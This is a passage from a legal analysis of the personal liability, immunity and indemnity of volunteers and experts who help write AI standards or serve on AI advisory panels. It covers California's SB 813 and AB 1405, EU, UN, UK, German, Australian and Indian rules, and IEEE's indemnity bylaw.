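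California's governor signed Senate Bill 813 on 9 September 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), lawmakers had amended it eight times since its introduction in February 2025, and many descriptions of it are therefore out of date.

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered legal protection to AI developers rather than volunteers. Private organisations would have certified AI models, and a developer sued over an injury would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care if its model was certified at the time. Analysts for the California Senate called this an "immunity shield" and recorded opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California. By July 2026 the bill instead created a seven-member state commission on AI standards. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that lawmakers then removed the commission and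 gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency.

The final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), beneath a summary that still describes the commission. By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide how an AI auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organisation", a body that the state recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. The agency must also convene working groups to advise on standards and criteria, and report their findings to the legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors".

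The act gives the members of these groups no immunity and does not cover their pay, their terms or how the agency should choose them. Its liability clauses concern other people. Under these clauses, failing to follow a standard does not by itself make anyone liable, and in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

An unpaid member can still use the Volunteer Protection Act, which would help an academic like A more than a salaried engineer like B.

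### Whether California would defend a member

State law may protect volunteers more than the federal statute does. California's Government Claims Act requires public bodies to defend their employees in lawsuits and pay the resulting judgments. The definition of "employee" in Counsel Stack's *California § 810.2* (2026) includes officers and servants, "whether or not compensated", and other unpaid workers, but not independent contractors.

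Kamala Harris, then California's Attorney General, and her deputy wrote that their office had repeatedly treated members of state boards, commissions and similar statutory bodies as employees with a right to defence and indemnity (Harris and Lee, 2015). An earlier opinion examined advisory bodies in more detail and was more cautious (Lungren and Summers, 1998). It concluded that the state must always cover "officers", people who exercise part of its sovereign power, such as spending public money or enforcing the law. Advisers rarely do that, and the same office had decided in 1963 that members of an advisory board on revising the Penal Code were not officers.

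Other appointees qualify only if they are employees in substance. Lungren and Summers took the test from ordinary employment law. The most important factor is how much control the agency has over the way the person does the work. Other factors include who provides the tools and the workplace, how long the service lasts, whether the work is part of the agency's regular business, and whether both sides believe they are creating an employment relationship.

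The new working groups only advise, so their members are almost certainly not officers. A court could decide either way on whether they are employees. The agency will presumably choose the topics and run the meetings, and the legislature has made the work part of the agency's job. Lungren and Summers also thought that covering advisers would encourage people to help the government without fear of a lawsuit. But an engineer from an AI company attends because of that job, is paid by the company, and may well give its opinion. A court could easily see such a person as a guest of the agency rather than an employee. An academic who spends a year drafting criteria at the agency's direction has a much stronger claim. The agency could improve everyone's position by stating in the appointment letter that it regards members as uncompensated servants of the state. A court would not have to accept the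 label, but it would be evidence of what both sides believed.

A member who does qualify gets substantial help, on conditions:

- The state must defend a civil case over something the member did within the scope of the work, if the member asks. Justia's *2009 California Government Code* (2009) gives the text of this duty in section 995, though not in its latest edition. The state can refuse in cases of actual fraud, corruption or actual malice.
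- Under section 825, in the current text from Counsel Stack, the member must make the request in writing at least ten days before trial and cooperate in good faith. The state then pays the judgment, or a settlement that it has agreed to. A member who settles without asking could end up paying.
- The state can agree with the member to run the defence but reserve its right not to pay. It then pays only if the evidence shows that the member was acting within the scope of the work.
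- The state does not pay punitive damages unless the legislature approves the payment. The legislature must first find that the member acted in good faith and without actual malice, and that paying is in the state's interest.

Section 820.2, printed in Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010), also protects public employees in California from liability for the result of exercising "the discretion vested in" them, even if they abuse it. Courts generally limit this immunity to real policy choices. It may not help an adviser much, because the law gives the discretion to the agency.

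### Competitors on a state board

No state law can simply exempt people from federal antitrust claims, and a meeting of engineers from competing companies is a likely source of such claims. The Supreme Court held in Parker v. Brown (1943) that states themselves are immune from antitrust law. Until 2015 most members of state boards assumed they shared this immunity.

The Court corrected them in North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists. Other dentists complained that people without a dental licence were whitening teeth at low prices, and the board sent at least 47 letters telling the unlicensed providers to stop. It also wrote to the owners of shopping malls that rented them space. State law did not specify that teeth whitening was dentistry. Most low-cost providers left the market, and the Federal Trade Commission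 (FTC) brought an antitrust case against the board.

The board argued that it was immune because it was a state agency. The Court ruled, by six votes to three, that being a state agency in name was not enough. A board with "a controlling number" of decision-makers active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state has a clear policy of replacing competition with regulation and state officials actively supervise the board's decisions. According to Harris and Lee, active supervision means that the supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, have the power to veto or change it, actually use that power, and not be a competitor. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that professionals may be unable to tell their ethical standards from their commercial interests, so he did not need to find that the dentists were dishonest.

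The ruling did not settle whether a "controlling number" means a majority or could include a minority that usually gets its way, a question Justice Alito raised in dissent. It also did not settle whether retired practitioners count as active in the market, which would matter to someone like C.

Losing the immunity does not mean anyone has broken the law. Harris and Lee note that most of what boards do raises no antitrust problem, and that safety standards based on objective expert judgment can help competition. They also thought that a decision about one licence in a large market would rarely harm competition. This may not hold for AI. California has many dentists, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a rule that shut out one of them could affect the whole market.

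The design of Senate Bill 813 reduces this risk. One remedy that Harris and Lee described was to make boards advisory and leave the formal decision to state officials, and the bill's working groups are already advisory. Engineers would still be at risk if they made agreements among themselves, for example that none of their companies will hire a particular auditor, because neither the agency's supervision nor the right to lobby a government would cover such an agreement.

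The Court said that states may defend board members and pay judgments against them. It did not decide whether members might be personally immune from damages, because the FTC had not asked for money. Teladoc, which arranges medical consultations by phone, tested the ruling in 2015 by suing the Texas Medical Board and its members in their official roles. It dropped the case in 2017 after Texas changed its law.

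Harris and Lee concluded that California could not refuse to defend a board member merely because the claim alleged an antitrust violation. They were less sure about triple damages, since the state normally may not pay punitive damages and a court might regard the extra two-thirds of an antitrust award as punitive. They thought this unlikely, because antitrust damages triple automatically, without a finding of malice and regardless of the defendant's wealth. If they were wrong, a board member who lost a case over $2 million of harm would owe $6 million, and the state might pay only $2 million of it. They suggested that the legislature settle the question, but section 825 still does not mention triple damages.

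### California's registry of AI auditors

On the same day, the governor signed Assembly Bill 1405, which regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses controls an AI system needs to comply with state law.

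The act would probably not affect the nonprofit in the invented case, because it tests models on its own initiative and not to check compliance with a California statute. A nonprofit that took on such compliance audits would have to register, which would affect its volunteers.

- An auditor cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the thing under audit. People who carry out an audit cannot seek or accept a job with that company until they have finished.
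- An auditor cannot take on an audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An engineer from a competing developer would be a risky choice.
- The auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years. That helps a volunteer who did careful work, but it also gives a claimant ten years of documents to demand.
- Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the matter to the Attorney General. The auditor gets notice first and a chance to fix or contest the problem.

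These duties fall mainly on the organisation, and the act gives neither auditors nor the people who help them any immunity. A claimant could cite a breach of the independence rules as evidence of carelessness. The act forbids auditors to retaliate against an "employee" who reports a violation, but does not specify whether that term covers unpaid reviewers.

### The European Union's scientific panel

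Members of the European Commission's Scientific Panel serve as individuals and must be independent of AI developers, so B could not join. Article 68 of the AI Act bars them from taking instructions from anyone and requires them to publish a declaration of interests. The Commission can apparently pay them for particular tasks, so some may not strictly be volunteers. The current terms should be in the appointment documents.

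The panel can alert the Commission that a particular model poses a serious risk. The Commission decides how to respond, so a developer would naturally sue the Commission. Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Union to compensate people for damage that its institutions or servants unlawfully cause. Claimants must sue in the Union's own courts and prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, a loss, and a causal link between the two.

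In 1995, after a debate in a scientific committee about cancer risk, the European Commission tightly limited an ingredient in a sun oil from Bergaderm, a French cosmetics company. Bergaderm became insolvent and sued the Commission, but not the individual scientists. It complained, among other things, about how the committee had handled the evidence. The Union's highest court rejected the claim in 2000.

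Their personal legal position is less clear. A protocol to the treaties gives Union officials and "other servants" immunity from legal proceedings over their official acts, but outside experts are not officials. The same protocol gives "customary" immunities to members of the Union's "advisory bodies". The treaties use that phrase for two large committees that represent regions and economic interests. A panel member could claim to belong to an advisory body too, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument. If an expert has no immunity, a developer could try to sue them in a national court under national law.

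The claim would be hard to win if it concerned a reasoned opinion that the panel delivered through the proper channel. It would be much easier to win if an expert repeated the accusation in an interview or leaked the developer's documents, since members owe a duty of confidentiality. Before starting work, a member should ask the Commission to confirm in writing that it would pay for a lawyer and any judgment against the member. An expert whom the Commission hires to evaluate a model directly should look for the same promise in the contract.

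### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and report on the opportunities and risks of AI. They have the strongest protection of any group described here if they count as "experts on missions" under the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946).

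These experts are immune from "legal process of every kind" for what they say, write or do in the course of their mission. The immunity covers defamation and antitrust claims and continues after the mission ends. Their papers are also inviolable, which should defeat a subpoena for documents about the panel's work.

The convention does not define an expert on a mission, but the International Court of Justice has interpreted the phrase twice. The first case concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian whom a UN human rights body had asked to write a report on young people. Romania stopped him from travelling to Geneva and claimed he was too ill to work. In 1989 the Court advised that the category includes anyone outside the UN's staff whom the UN entrusts with a mission. Such experts have the immunity whether or not they travel, and can rely on it against their own country unless that country made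 a reservation when it joined the convention. The UN had told the Court that it treated members of its committees and commissions as experts on missions.

Members of the AI panel very probably fit this description, because the General Assembly gave them a task that they carry out for the UN. No court appears to have ruled on the panel.

The immunity was tested in a defamation case against Dato' Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges. In 1995 he told a magazine that some companies seemed to have influenced Malaysian courts. Several companies sued him in Malaysia for a total of more than $100 million. The UN Secretary-General certified that he had spoken as part of his mission, but the Malaysian courts refused to end the case on that basis.

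In 1999, when Cumaraswamy had been a defendant for more than two years, the International Court advised by fourteen votes to one that he was immune. It said that a national court may reject the Secretary-General's finding on immunity only for the most compelling reasons, and must decide the issue at the start of the case. It also held that Malaysia had to protect him from any costs its courts imposed.

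An AI panel member's immunity belongs to the UN, and the Secretary-General has a duty to waive it if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. It covers only what the member says or does as part of the mission. Cumaraswamy's interview qualified partly because UN rapporteurs regularly speak to the press about their work. A panel member who repeats a finding in a paper for a university laboratory, or in paid advice to an investor, is probably acting outside the mission. The immunity also would not stop an employer from dismissing the member.

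A volunteer's protection can also depend on how the body was created. In the 2000s, UN lawyers advised that the 1946 convention did not cover people serving on boards created by the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, even though a UN secretariat supported their work. Volunteers on an AI body that a group of countries set up through a separate treaty might not be covered either.

### The United Kingdom's promise to its advisers

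The British government indemnifies its scientific advisers but does not give them immunity. Codes of practice for government advisory committees contain a standard statement that, subject to conditions, members will not have to pay out of their own money for a civil liability arising from their committee work. Committees have used at least two versions of these conditions.

One version of the promise covers members only if they acted "honestly, reasonably, in good faith and without negligence". The other covers members who acted honestly and in good faith, unless they were reckless. If A had written the scoring code for a British committee and a court found the mistake careless, the second version would cover the damages and the first would not. The first version is most useful to members who win their case, and they mainly need their legal costs covered.

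The codes describe legal claims against individual members as very exceptional, but warn that a member could be personally liable for a fraudulent or negligent statement that causes someone a loss, or for misusing confidential information. A claim over a false verdict on a named AI model would be of the first kind.

The promise is government policy, not a statute, so a new member should ask the sponsoring department for a letter that repeats it. The letter should specify which version applies, cover both the member's legal costs and the other side's, and name the person who decides whether a member was negligent or reckless. Outside experts who help the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, should not assume they count as committee members. If they work under a consultancy contract or on loan from a university, their protection depends on that contract.

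## Members of national and European standards committees outside the United States

A British engineer who helps to write an AI standard usually does so for the British Standards Institution (BSI) rather than a government department, so the promise departments make to their advisers does not apply. BSI has a Royal Charter, and its *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) records its commitments to the government as the national standards body. National bodies also send the experts who write international and European standards, so there are several organisations between the person who writes a sentence and anyone it harms.

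### Who could be liable for a drafting error

Suppose a European standard for AI systems that read medical scans contains a wrong formula for the error rate. A system that should have failed the test passes, and it misses a patient's tumour. The patient would normally sue the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software without proof of carelessness. Patients will therefore have even less reason to sue whoever wrote the formula, unless the manufacturer is insolvent.

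Section 823 of the German Civil Code makes people personally liable if they carelessly injure someone. It would be hard to trace an injury to one expert on a standards committee, because a working group revises the text and national bodies comment and vote on it. Like American negligence law, the section does not generally cover purely financial losses.

English law draws a similar line. In Williams v Natural Life Health Foods (1998), the House of Lords ruled that a company director was not liable for careless business advice because he had not personally assumed responsibility to the people who relied on it. The courts treat physical injury differently. In Perrett v Collins (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft owed a duty of care to an injured passenger. Helper C is the closest of the three to that inspector.

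Employers are usually liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. DIN's guideline for committees (2025) requires an organisation to authorise each expert to represent its opinions and interests. DIN's guide for newcomers, *1 … 2 … 3 … dabei!*, explains that this is because committee decisions often have large economic consequences. A claimant could use the signed authorisation to connect the employer with the draft standard. The authorisation also helps the expert, because German courts generally make employers bear the cost when an outsider sues an employee over slight carelessness at work, and part of the cost for ordinary carelessness.

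British experts have a less certain link to their employers. On a BSI committee they represent the organisation that nominated them, but in an international or European working group they are "neither expected nor permitted to represent any interest group", according to BSI's *A standard for standards* (2021). An employer could cite that rule as a reason not to pay.

In Watson v British Boxing Board of Control (2000), the Court of Appeal held the board liable to a boxer whose brain injury was worse because the board's rules did not require adequate medical care at the ringside. The board controlled the sport, whereas national standards bodies such as BSI and DIN cannot make anyone follow a standard. They also have to publish each European standard as a national standard, even if they voted against it.

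The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are associations under Belgian law, and the international body ISO is an association under Swiss law. They run the standards process and approve the result, but experts from the national bodies write the text. No court appears to have held any of the three bodies liable for an error in a standard.

The applicable law depends mainly on where the harm happens. Under the EU's Rome II regulation, a German expert whose mistake injures a patient in France would normally face French law. A German volunteer statute might then not protect the expert from the patient's claim, though the expert could still rely on it to seek indemnity from a German association.

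### What the national bodies promise

BSI's rules give committee members a duty but no matching protection. All members, including chairs, have "a duty of care both to BSI and to users of BSI's publications". A claimant would quote those words to argue that the member had accepted responsibility towards people who use the standard. BSI could reply that this is an internal rule of conduct and that the document states it is not intended to be a contract. That is a good reply, but removing the reference to users would be safer for members. BSI also disclaims its own liability for what it publishes, but the disclaimer does not mention members.

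According to BSI's *Standards-Makers Policy* (2023), the work is "a voluntary endeavour and as such is self-funded". The policy commits BSI to providing online tools, meeting facilities and support, but contains no indemnity, insurance or promise to pay for a lawyer. BSI's *Committee Member Role Description* makes members who take on an international role responsible for finding and following the other organisation's rules.

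Two of BSI's procedures are useful in a dispute. Members must tell senior management at once if anyone asks them to give evidence about their committee work, which at least alerts BSI that someone needs a lawyer. Members can also have a personal statement recorded in the minutes. BSI does not take verbatim notes, so a member who warned the committee about a wrong formula should have the warning recorded this way.

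An indemnity might exist elsewhere, such as in BSI's bye-laws, which make committee members one of its two classes of members. BSI supplies the full bye-laws on request. A new member should ask for them, and for a written answer on whether BSI would pay for a defence, before relying on BSI for protection.

DIN's guideline has no clause on liability or indemnity. Under the guideline, the committees are "Normungsorgane" (organs for standardisation) and must put DIN's overall interests before their own. The word "organ" could matter under the German statute.

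Standards Australia brings together more than 5,000 experts nominated by over 1,200 organisations, according to its guide *How to Participate*. The guide is about recruitment, so it would not normally include a promise of indemnity. A nominee should check the terms of appointment and also ask the nominating organisation, because it and Standards Australia may each assume that the other provides the indemnity.

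### Germany's statutory indemnity

Sections 31a and 31b of the German Civil Code protect two groups of volunteers in associations. Section 31a covers members of an association's organs and its "special representatives", who run particular parts of its business. Section 31b covers ordinary members when they carry out tasks the association has given them.

1. The association cannot recover its own losses from the volunteer unless the volunteer acted intentionally or with gross negligence. If they disagree about this, the association has to prove it.
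2. If the volunteer owes damages to an outsider, the association must take over the debt, again unless the volunteer acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

The volunteer is therefore liable to the injured outsider. If a German association's volunteer carelessly caused €200,000 of harm, the outsider could win a judgment against the volunteer, who could then require the association to pay it. If the association had only €50,000, the volunteer would owe the remaining €150,000. The American Volunteer Protection Act would have barred the claim against the volunteer.

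The protection applies only to volunteers whose pay is within a set limit. Geckle's *Das neue Ehrenamtspaket* (2013) gave the limit as €720 a year, and it later rose to €840. According to the Bundestag, the German parliament, fear of liability regularly deters people from volunteering, particularly for board positions. Its Finance Committee backed a higher limit to reduce the personal risk further, and Sport für Sachsen's *Neuerungen 2026* (2026), a summary for sports clubs, reports that the limit is now €3,300.

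A is unpaid and would easily meet that condition. C's $5,000 stipend would not, although it is much closer to this limit than to the American limit of $500. B has the same problem as in the United States, because the sections refer to pay for the activity without specifying who pays it. B would probably do better to rely on the employer's duty to its staff.

It is doubtful whether sections 31a and 31b cover DIN's experts. DIN is a registered association, but its members are mainly companies and other organisations, and an expert does not become a member by joining a committee, so section 31b fits badly. Under section 31a, the expert could argue that a "Normungsorgan" is an organ of the association. DIN could answer that its guideline has a separate chapter on how the committees work with "the organs of DIN", which implies that the committees are not organs themselves. German courts were making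 associations bear some of their volunteers' liability before either section existed, so an expert who falls outside the wording might still succeed by analogy. DIN could settle the question by adding a sentence to its guideline.

Committee members could also be grossly negligent after a standard is published. DIN Media's *Anwenden von DIN-Normen* recommends monitoring how a new standard works in practice and collecting users' experiences. A committee that does this will find mistakes sooner, but it will also have a record of complaints, and members who ignore a serious complaint may lose their liability protection.

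### Britain, Australia and India

The United Kingdom's Social Action, Responsibility and Heroism Act 2015 applies in England and Wales. Under the Act, a judge deciding whether someone was negligent must consider whether they were acting for the benefit of society and whether they generally took a responsible approach to other people's safety. The Act provides no immunity or money. Courts could already consider these factors, so it probably changes few results. A committee member who was sued would cite the Act, but it is not a good reason to join a committee.

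Australian state laws protect volunteers much more strongly. Victoria's Wrongs Act 1958 protects volunteers who do community work in good faith for a community organisation, and transfers their liability to the organisation. Because the test is good faith, an honest volunteer may keep the protection even after serious carelessness. Victoria also appears to count people as volunteers if they would have received the same wages without doing the work, which would help B.

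Protection is uncertain because writing an AI standard may not count as "community work". Victoria's list of purposes includes promoting science, so a standards committee there has a reasonable argument that its work qualifies. In New South Wales the work has to be charitable, benevolent, philanthropic, sporting, educational or cultural. Standards Australia is a company limited by guarantee and registered with the national charities commission, according to its *Standards Hub Release Notes*. This supports the argument that its work is charitable but does not settle whether each committee's work is. Some Australian statutes also do not protect volunteers against defamation claims, which matters more to people who judge named products than to people who write general standards. A separate federal act covers volunteers for the federal government and would not normally apply to Standards Australia.

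The Bureau of Indian Standards Act 2016, which governs India's national standards body, bars lawsuits against the government and against members, officers and employees of the Bureau over anything they do in good faith under the Act. This protection does not depend on whether the work is charitable or how much anyone earns. But "member" may mean only the people on the Bureau's governing and advisory bodies, so an outside engineer on a technical committee should ask the Bureau to confirm in writing whether the protection covers them.

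| Rule or promise | Who is covered | What loses the cover | Who pays the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, sections 31a and 31b | People in an association's organs, its special representatives, and members doing its work, for up to €3,300 a year. DIN's experts are doubtful. | Intent or gross negligence | Not stated. The association must take over damages. A losing claimant normally pays the winner's statutory legal fees. |
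| England and Wales, 2015 Act | Anyone accused of carelessness while acting for the benefit of society | No fixed point, because the judge only weighs the conduct | Nobody under the Act. A losing claimant normally pays part of the costs. |
| BSI's 2023 policy | Nobody. It contains no promise on liability. | Not applicable | No promise |
| DIN's 2025 guideline | Nobody. It contains no promise on liability. | Not applicable | No promise |
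| Victoria, Wrongs Act 1958 | Volunteers doing community work for a community organisation. Standards work probably qualifies. | Bad faith, acting outside the role or against instructions, or impairment by alcohol or drugs | Not stated. The organisation becomes liable instead, so it has a reason to defend the claim. |
| India, 2016 Act | Members, officers and employees of the Bureau. Technical committee members are uncertain. | Bad faith | Not stated |

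Most of these cases depend on how the statute defines its terms, so anyone relying on a British, Australian or Indian statute should read its current text. None of the rules in the table clearly provides a committee member with a lawyer in the first month.

### When the standard has legal effect

Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission requests to support EU law. Small Business Standards' *A Practical Guide for SMEs* (2024) explains that each one has an annex showing how its requirements relate to those of the law, and that manufacturers can prove compliance in another way.

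The AI Act's presumption of conformity gives an injured person a better argument about reliance. In the American pool cases, the claimants had to show that manufacturers could be expected to follow the standard, whereas the AI Act's system is designed to encourage developers to follow it. The annex also contains specific claims that particular clauses satisfy particular legal requirements, which may be easier to prove wrong than a general recommendation.

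The presumption does not make the drafter responsible for the product, nor does it fully protect the developer in a lawsuit over an injury. DIN warns that following a standard is no free pass ("Freibrief"), though it makes correct conduct easier to prove. The Commission also decides whether to publish the standard's reference, which puts another decision between the drafter and any harm.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered the status of these standards in James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt (2016). Elliott had built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors and ceilings cracked. Elliott sued the supplier for breach of contract, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for the stone.

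The Court held that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard with a published reference "forms part of EU law", even though a private body wrote it. It also held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the supplier had broken the contract. Nobody had sued CEN, the Irish standards body or a committee member, so the ruling did not decide whether any of them could be liable.

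A claimant could argue from the ruling that the Union should pay for errors in a standard that forms part of its law. Judges would then look at the Commission's role, because the Court relied on the fact that the Commission requests, supervises and publishes these standards. This reasoning focuses on the Commission rather than the individual drafter, but it does not give drafters immunity or make CEN's experts EU officials.

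In Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland (2017), the Court considered a claim by Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received breast implants from the French manufacturer PIP. PIP had used cheap industrial silicone and later became insolvent. Schmitt sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the "notified body" that had assessed PIP's quality system under EU rules on medical devices, arguing that unannounced inspections would have exposed the fraud.

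The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the implants, but had to take all necessary steps if it had evidence that a device might not comply. The rules existed to protect patients, but national law determined whether a patient could claim damages from the notified body. Schmitt lost in Germany. In 2020, in another case over PIP implants, Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. Some French courts have ordered TÜV to pay compensation.

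The ruling is therefore a better guide for C than for a committee that writes a general standard. TÜV was paid to assess one manufacturer, and its duty became stricter once it had evidence of a problem, whereas a volunteer on a CEN committee does not assess anyone. If the volunteer also reviews AI systems for a notified body, that role carries most of the risk, but it may also come with better cover. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance unless the member state accepts the liability or does the assessment itself, but it has no such requirement for the committees that write the standards.

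## Reading and drafting a promise of indemnity

An indemnity can pay many of the costs that the statutes leave to the volunteer, including legal fees when the volunteer wins. IEEE's indemnity is worth reading closely because its wording is public, it extends to the association's AI working groups, and volunteers argued with IEEE about its meaning for more than twelve years. The quotations below come from Bylaw I-300.3 in the edition IEEE posted in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). IEEE's board can amend the bylaws, so a volunteer should compare the quotations with the current edition.

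### Who IEEE covers, and for what

IEEE "shall indemnify" four groups of people, "to the extent permitted by law":

- its directors and officers, present and former;
- its volunteers and employees, provided that they and the activity they work on are "duly authorized";
- people who served at its request as directors or officers of another organisation;
- members of the committees responsible for its employee benefit plans.

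To be covered by the promise, someone on a standards committee has to qualify as an authorised volunteer. The bylaw sets no limit on pay, and IEEE has long treated engineers on a company salary as volunteers, so B would do better under this promise than under the Volunteer Protection Act. C's position is less clear, because the bylaw does not define "volunteer" and C receives a stipend from the body itself.

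IEEE's indemnity applies only if IEEE has authorised both the person and the activity. The members of its AI working groups are organisations, so a representative should check that their own name is in IEEE's records. A technical expert invited to a few meetings should keep the invitation.

IEEE's indemnity covers judgments, fines, settlements and reasonable expenses, including lawyers' fees. IEEE pays only expenses that the person "actually and necessarily incurred", so it could refuse part of an expensive firm's bill. The person must also be a party to the case, or someone must have threatened to make them one. A lawyer's letter threatening to sue should be enough, but a subpoena to a volunteer whom nobody is suing probably isn't, so that volunteer would have to pay for their own lawyer.

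The bylaw does not specify when IEEE pays.

### What the board has to find

IEEE's board of 31 directors must find that a volunteer's service was "duly authorized" before the volunteer is indemnified. The volunteer doesn't also need a finding of good faith, and loses the indemnity only if the board finds bad faith.

The board can also refuse if it finds that the service was "inconsistent with the purposes or objectives of IEEE". Under the bylaw, those purposes are found in IEEE's bylaws, policies and board resolutions, and in the procedures of whichever part of IEEE ran the activity, which is a lot for a technical volunteer to read. IEEE's procedures for AI working groups also require participants to follow all applicable national and international laws, the codes of conduct and ethics, and the standards board's bylaws and operations manual.

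A volunteer has a good answer if the board refuses indemnity over a minor slip, because the conduct has to be inconsistent with IEEE's purposes or objectives. Missing a deadline for circulating minutes hardly is. Conflicts of interest are a greater risk to the volunteer. Under Bylaw I-300.2, anyone who holds an IEEE office, including a place on a committee, must disclose a conflict and stay out of the discussion and the vote. A conflict exists if the decision could materially affect the person's professional or financial concerns. Read literally, this would stop many company engineers from voting on the standards they came to write. IEEE plainly does not apply it that way, but a board looking for a reason to refuse indemnity could cite it.

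The board also decides what IEEE's governing documents mean, so a volunteer with a doubtful claim has to argue it before the people who control the money and can change the wording. The conflict rule gives some protection, because a director with a personal stake in the claim has to step aside.

### The link to New York law

IEEE's bylaws must comply with New York's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law, and the volunteer has to meet the standards of conduct "set forth in Section 722 or established by Section 721" of that law.

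Section 722 (New York State Senate, *Authorization for indemnification of directors and officers*) allows a corporation to indemnify a director or officer who acted in good faith, for a purpose they reasonably believed to be in the corporation's best interests. In a criminal case, they must also have had no reasonable cause to believe their conduct was unlawful. Losing or settling a case does not by itself create a presumption that they failed to meet these conditions.

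Carelessness is not part of this test. If A honestly tried to help but never checked the scoring code, a court might find A grossly negligent, and A would then lose the federal immunity. A could still meet the standard in section 722, so an indemnity on IEEE's terms might pay even though the federal statute no longer protected A.

Section 721 sets an outer limit. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Not-for-Profit Corporation Law Section 721*, a corporation cannot indemnify a director or officer if a final judgment against them establishes any of these:

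- they acted in bad faith, and this was material to the case;
- they were actively and deliberately dishonest, and this was material to the case;
- they personally gained money or another advantage to which they had no legal right.

The word "or" between the two section numbers in IEEE's bylaw gives volunteers a useful argument. Someone who settles has no judgment against them, so they stay within section 721 without having to prove what they believed. The board could still find bad faith itself.

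Both sections concern directors and officers. Section 721 leaves the rights of other personnel to contract and the general law, so IEEE is freer to make committee members a generous promise. But a committee member who is not an officer probably can't use section 724, in Counsel Stack's *Indemnification of directors and officers by a court* (2026), which requires a court to award whatever section 722 authorises even if the board has refused. That member would have to sue IEEE for breaking the promise in its bylaw.

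New York also limits indemnity when the corporation itself sues. If IEEE sued one of its officers, section 722 would allow IEEE to cover the officer's legal costs and any settlement, but not a judgment. If the case settled or the officer lost, a court would have to decide that the payment was fair before IEEE could make it.

### The vote of November 2003

In March 2003 the executive committee of IEEE 802, which writes the standards for Ethernet and Wi-Fi, refused to confirm the officers whom a new working group, 802.20, had elected. An appeal panel sent the question back and required the minutes to record the reasons for rejecting any officer. Paul Nikolich, the committee's chair, therefore told members to write their reasons on the ballot if they voted against confirmation.

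Each of those members was about to sign a written criticism of named people. Before the vote, Nikolich asked IEEE to confirm that its indemnity would protect them. Judy Gorman, managing director of IEEE's standards association, replied on 6 November that members had the indemnity "as long as they follow the rules", but advised them to keep their reasons factual to avoid questions about it. She added that nobody was "absolutely assured" of full indemnification, even someone who behaved perfectly, and that the committee's cover would be questionable if it acted in an "arbitrary, illegal, or potentially defamatory fashion".

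One member concluded that an indemnity that depends on a later, subjective judgment is "effectively nonexistent". Nikolich wrote that most of the committee held similar views. On 10 November, just before the committee took up the question again, four members left the meeting. One read aloud a statement that they were leaving because of the perceived lack of indemnification, and the others agreed. Everyone who stayed and voted against the officers had checked that their own employer would indemnify them.

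Two weeks later, Nikolich (2003) complained to IEEE's management in *Indemnification Policy Concerns*. He asked whether Gorman's email was a binding interpretation of the bylaw. He also objected that no volunteer could know every policy and resolution before acting, so IEEE could decide afterwards that a volunteer had broken one and refuse to pay. He thought this discouraged debate and left the work mostly to people whom a large employer would protect.

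Nikolich was right to question the email, which made the promise look weaker than it was. The bylaw does not exclude arbitrary or "potentially defamatory" conduct. A member who honestly wrote a mistaken criticism of a candidate would have acted in good faith, and would need the indemnity if sued for defamation. Gorman also confused the promise to indemnify with the insurance behind it, explaining "full" as "insured through to the end". IEEE's choices about insurance affect how it raises the money but do not reduce what it owes under the bylaw.

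Nobody can be certain beforehand of being indemnified, because the board makes its findings after the event. New York law would also prevent an unconditional promise to directors and officers. But a body can make the outcome much easier to predict by narrowing the exclusions and deciding early, and IEEE's bylaw does neither.

IEEE's managers met to discuss the problem. In a follow-up message to the committee, Paul Nikolich reported that a staff member had mentioned the Volunteer Protection Act. The Act did not resolve his complaint, since it does not pay for a lawyer and may not protect people on an employer's salary.

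### Twelve years of clarification

In July 2005 the standards association's lawyer, Lindsay, told members of IEEE 802 that their actions "(or inactions)" could deprive both them and IEEE of protection. IEEE was then considering a grievance panel for complaints of anticompetitive behaviour, and might withdraw a project's authorisation if a complaint proved true.

A dispute over Wi-Fi in autumn 2005 showed how easily volunteers can step outside an indemnity's coverage. Three groups had submitted competing proposals for a new version of the standard, and the 802.11 task group voted by 195 to 2, with 3 abstentions, to give them time to produce a joint proposal. Nikolich (2005), in *IEEE SA position on unofficial 802 related activities*, warned that the joint work was outside the formal process despite the vote, so IEEE would not indemnify anyone for it. One committee member asked in reply whether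 the policy was written down anywhere.

An AI committee would create the same gap if a few members settled the hardest part of a draft in a private chat group. The chair can close the gap by recording the group, its members and its task in the minutes, if the body's rules allow the chair to set up such groups.

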